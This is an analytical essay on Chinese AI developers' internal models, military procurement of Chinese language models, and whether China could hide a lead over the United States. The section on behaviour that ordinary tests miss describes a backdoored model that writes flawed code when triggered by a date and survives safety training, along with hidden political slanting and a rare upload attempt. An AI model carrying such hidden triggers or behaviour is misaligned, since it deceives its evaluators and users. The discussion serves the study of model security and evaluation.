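No Chinese developer regularly discloses how long it waits between finishing a model and releasing it. A few facts set a minimum.

| Developer | What is publicly known | Wait before release |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Its December 2024 report on V3 mentions using an internal R1 model to produce training data | At least 25 days for some version of R1 |
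| Alibaba | It previewed Qwen3.8-Max in July 2026 and opened the API on 3 August | At least about two weeks |
| Z.ai | It held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks after announcing the model | Unknown before the announcement |
| Moonshot | It published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after announcing the model | Unknown before the announcement |
| ByteDance | Nothing | Unknown |

The real waits may be much longer. Regulation probably accounts for some of the delay, because developers must pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot or similar service to the public. Remler says that China's internet regulator keeps a central register of these products and can demand access to training data and model parameters. The Chinese government can therefore learn about a model before any foreigner does. But the rules cover only services offered to the public, so a company may use a model internally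 without registering it.

American companies also have internal models, reportedly far stronger than those they sell. Outsiders know more about these than about Chinese internal models, because Anthropic has acknowledged such a model and four American developers let METR examine theirs. No Chinese developer seems to have given an outside evaluator similar access and allowed it to publish the results.

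### Zhipu and the military's cyber force

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) can download and retrain an open model as easily as anyone else. Its researchers had adapted Meta's Llama by 2024, and they now have stronger Chinese models to start from.

Annex A of the House chairmen's November 2026 report concerns Z.ai, which the committees call Zhipu, and the PLA Cyberspace Force. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), the committees reported that people associated with the force's 1st Bureau had visited Z.ai's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees understood the bureau's work to include intercepting communications, cyber espionage and electronic warfare, and had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company. In American intelligence reports, "moderate confidence" usually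 means that information is plausible and credibly sourced but not corroborated well enough for a firmer judgment.

The committees did not say what the visitors discussed. The visitors might have come to buy a product, ask for a modified model or warn the company about its security. The visits are therefore not evidence of a secret military version of GLM.

Z.ai seems not to have answered the allegation in public. When the US Commerce Department put the company on its export blacklist in January 2025 for helping to modernise the Chinese military, Z.ai objected that the decision had no factual basis. In October 2026 Bloomberg reported that four of the founders had previously worked on a research project part-funded by an institute that MI5, Britain's domestic security service, links to Chinese intelligence (Seyfferth (2026), in *Bloomberg*). This too is weak evidence of what the company does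 for the military now.

### What the Chinese military asks to buy

Purchasing records are better evidence, because the PLA publishes many of its requests to suppliers. The 2025 examples below come from *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The others come from IANS's account of the House report.

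| Date | Models requested | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | Office network, with local adaptation |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek and others | Training range for cyber operations |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B | Modelling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, flight-path analysis and comparing images |
| January 2026 | DeepSeek and Qwen | Command information system |
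| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax | Writing software and building agents on a network without internet access |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek | Training range for cyber operations |

Both requests for a cyber range mention "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", so they may be stages of one project. McFaul and Bresnick also found a request for a DeepSeek-based system to control a group of unmanned vehicles.

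These documents show what military units wanted, not what they received or used, and the House committees identified no live operation that used DeepSeek. Many of the projects look experimental. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024, most of which had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. It found none for a major weapons system, but its collection excludes classified documents, where such requests would be most likely to appear. The requests are no longer online, so the work is harder for others to check.

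Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of notices naming DeepSeek in about six months. These were a tiny fraction of the total on the military's purchasing site, which they put at around 25,000 notices a day. Private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts, but CSET found that state-owned companies and defence institutes made up 11 of the 15 most frequent winners of military AI contracts as a whole. Cheung and Lau also describe doubts inside the military about unstable response times and about tests too small to be statistically convincing. China's defence ministry and DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions about military use, according to The Jerusalem Post.

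A foreign evaluator can examine the DeepSeek or GLM model that a military unit starts with, but not the data the unit adds. The threat analysis company Recorded Future (2025) describes a patent application in which a state-owned defence institute proposed training a language model on intercepted communications, reports from human sources and other intelligence. A review of more than 80 papers and patents found that Chinese military researchers had used answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train small, specialised systems that run locally (ChinaTechNews, *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems*, 2026).

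Further training alone made GLM-5.3 much better at hacking than GLM-5.2, and a military laboratory with good data might achieve a similar improvement without publishing anything. Foreign governments could estimate the possible improvement by retraining the public model on hacking tasks, but CAISI did not do this in its published assessments.

The American military has private uses of AI too. Remler cites reports that Claude helped with targeting in a 2026 American operation that struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in its first 24 hours. China can't download Claude, so its analysts can't even start from the model's weights, as American analysts can when they study a military system built on DeepSeek.

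### Behaviour that ordinary tests miss

In their fifth finding, the House chairmen wrote that the risks grow as Chinese models become more capable, and that the models' behaviour and security can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect.

The chairmen's concern about the models' growing ability is mainly about how people use them. They warned in their foreword that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest open model for a few thousand dollars of computing (House Homeland Security Committee). They also cited public reports that a hacker who breached several South Korean financial institutions in the autumn of 2026 used a Chinese penetration-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Such misuse is a serious danger, but open weights make it easier to study.

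Hidden behaviour is harder to study because testers may not know what to look for. CrowdStrike found R1's extra coding flaws only by varying politically sensitive details in its prompts, and the upload attempt that Cohere saw was extremely rare. In Uganda, developers retrained an Alibaba model to build a chatbot in a local language. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, the chatbot repeated Beijing's preferred account of China, but it also softened criticism of Uganda's own government, which a tester who asked only about Taiwan and Tiananmen would have missed.

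A developer could also hide a behaviour deliberately. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. No public investigation has shown that a Chinese company has done this, but passing ordinary tests doesn't prove that a model has no such trigger.

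American models have the same weakness, since the method works on any language model. Foreigners can search the internals of gpt-oss or Muse Spark Open for unusual behaviour, as they can with DeepSeek's models, but not those of GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

### Could China be hiding a large lead?

Given these gaps, China could have better models than any that foreigners have tested, but a large hidden lead over the United States is much less likely. McFaul and Bresnick, who have read thousands of military purchasing documents, write that to their knowledge commercial laboratories rather than the government build China's most capable models. The military's requests for DeepSeek and Qwen are consistent with this, since it would have less reason to buy them if it had much better models of its own.

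A Chinese developer that kept a far better model secret would also lose customers and staff to its rivals, because Chinese developers compete closely for both.

Chips are another constraint. Remler cites an estimate that without exports of advanced chips to China, the United States would have more than ten times as much computing capacity as China. The real ratio may be lower, because in December 2025 Washington opened a route for selling Nvidia's H200 chips there. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, said in early 2026 that the gap with the United States might be widening. Zhu acknowledged that ByteDance was clearly behind OpenAI and Anthropic, and cited industry estimates that American laboratories train on several times as much text as Chinese ones. The admission is fairly credible because Zhu made it at a scholarship ceremony, where a company would normally want to impress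 future recruits.

Timing makes a hidden lead harder still. Release dates can mislead if one country's companies wait longer than the other's:

lag when models are finished = lag at release + American wait − Chinese wait

If the lag at release is six months, as CAISI (2026) found for GLM-5.2, and American companies hold a finished model for two months, a Chinese company would need to have held a comparable model for eight months to have finished it at the same time as the Americans. To have finished it first, the company would need to have held it even longer. Z.ai would have had to complete GLM-5.2 around October 2025, then publish the weaker GLM-5 in February 2026 while keeping the better model secret. With the seven-month average lag since 2023 that Mahmood (2026) cites from Epoch AI, matching the Americans would require holding a model for nine months.

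The argument is weakest for ByteDance. 邓 and 张 repeat a Bloomberg report that its managers were considering capital spending of $70 billion in 2026 and $100 billion in 2027. ByteDance has trained Seed-OSS on Chinese-made chips and plans to train larger models on them, so American export controls may constrain it less in future. A hidden lead in one specialised skill is also more plausible than a general one. Training an existing model further on hacking, for instance, needs far less computing power than building a new flagship model, and a security service might prefer never to reveal the result.

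Several kinds of evidence would count against the view that China has no large hidden lead. If ByteDance released a model much better than the best American ones, and its records showed it had finished the model many months earlier, the assumption about competition would be wrong. Military units might also start asking for abilities that no public model has, or investigators might trace a cyberattack to a Chinese system with such abilities.

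Unexplained computing power would be another warning sign. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) identifies 856 organisations involved in building China's AI data centres, at least 88 of them with ties to the military, the defence industry or organisations under American sanctions. It projects total capacity of more than 750 billion billion operations a second. If that figure refers to the numerical precision used for training, a twentieth of the capacity, running at a third of its rated speed, could complete 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for large models in Beijing's draft export controls, in about three months. China may therefore have enough hardware for a secret training run of that size, although the machines are spread across many sites and most presumably have other work. To show that such a run was taking place, an analyst would need to find a large cluster whose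 chips and electricity use no known company or customer could explain.
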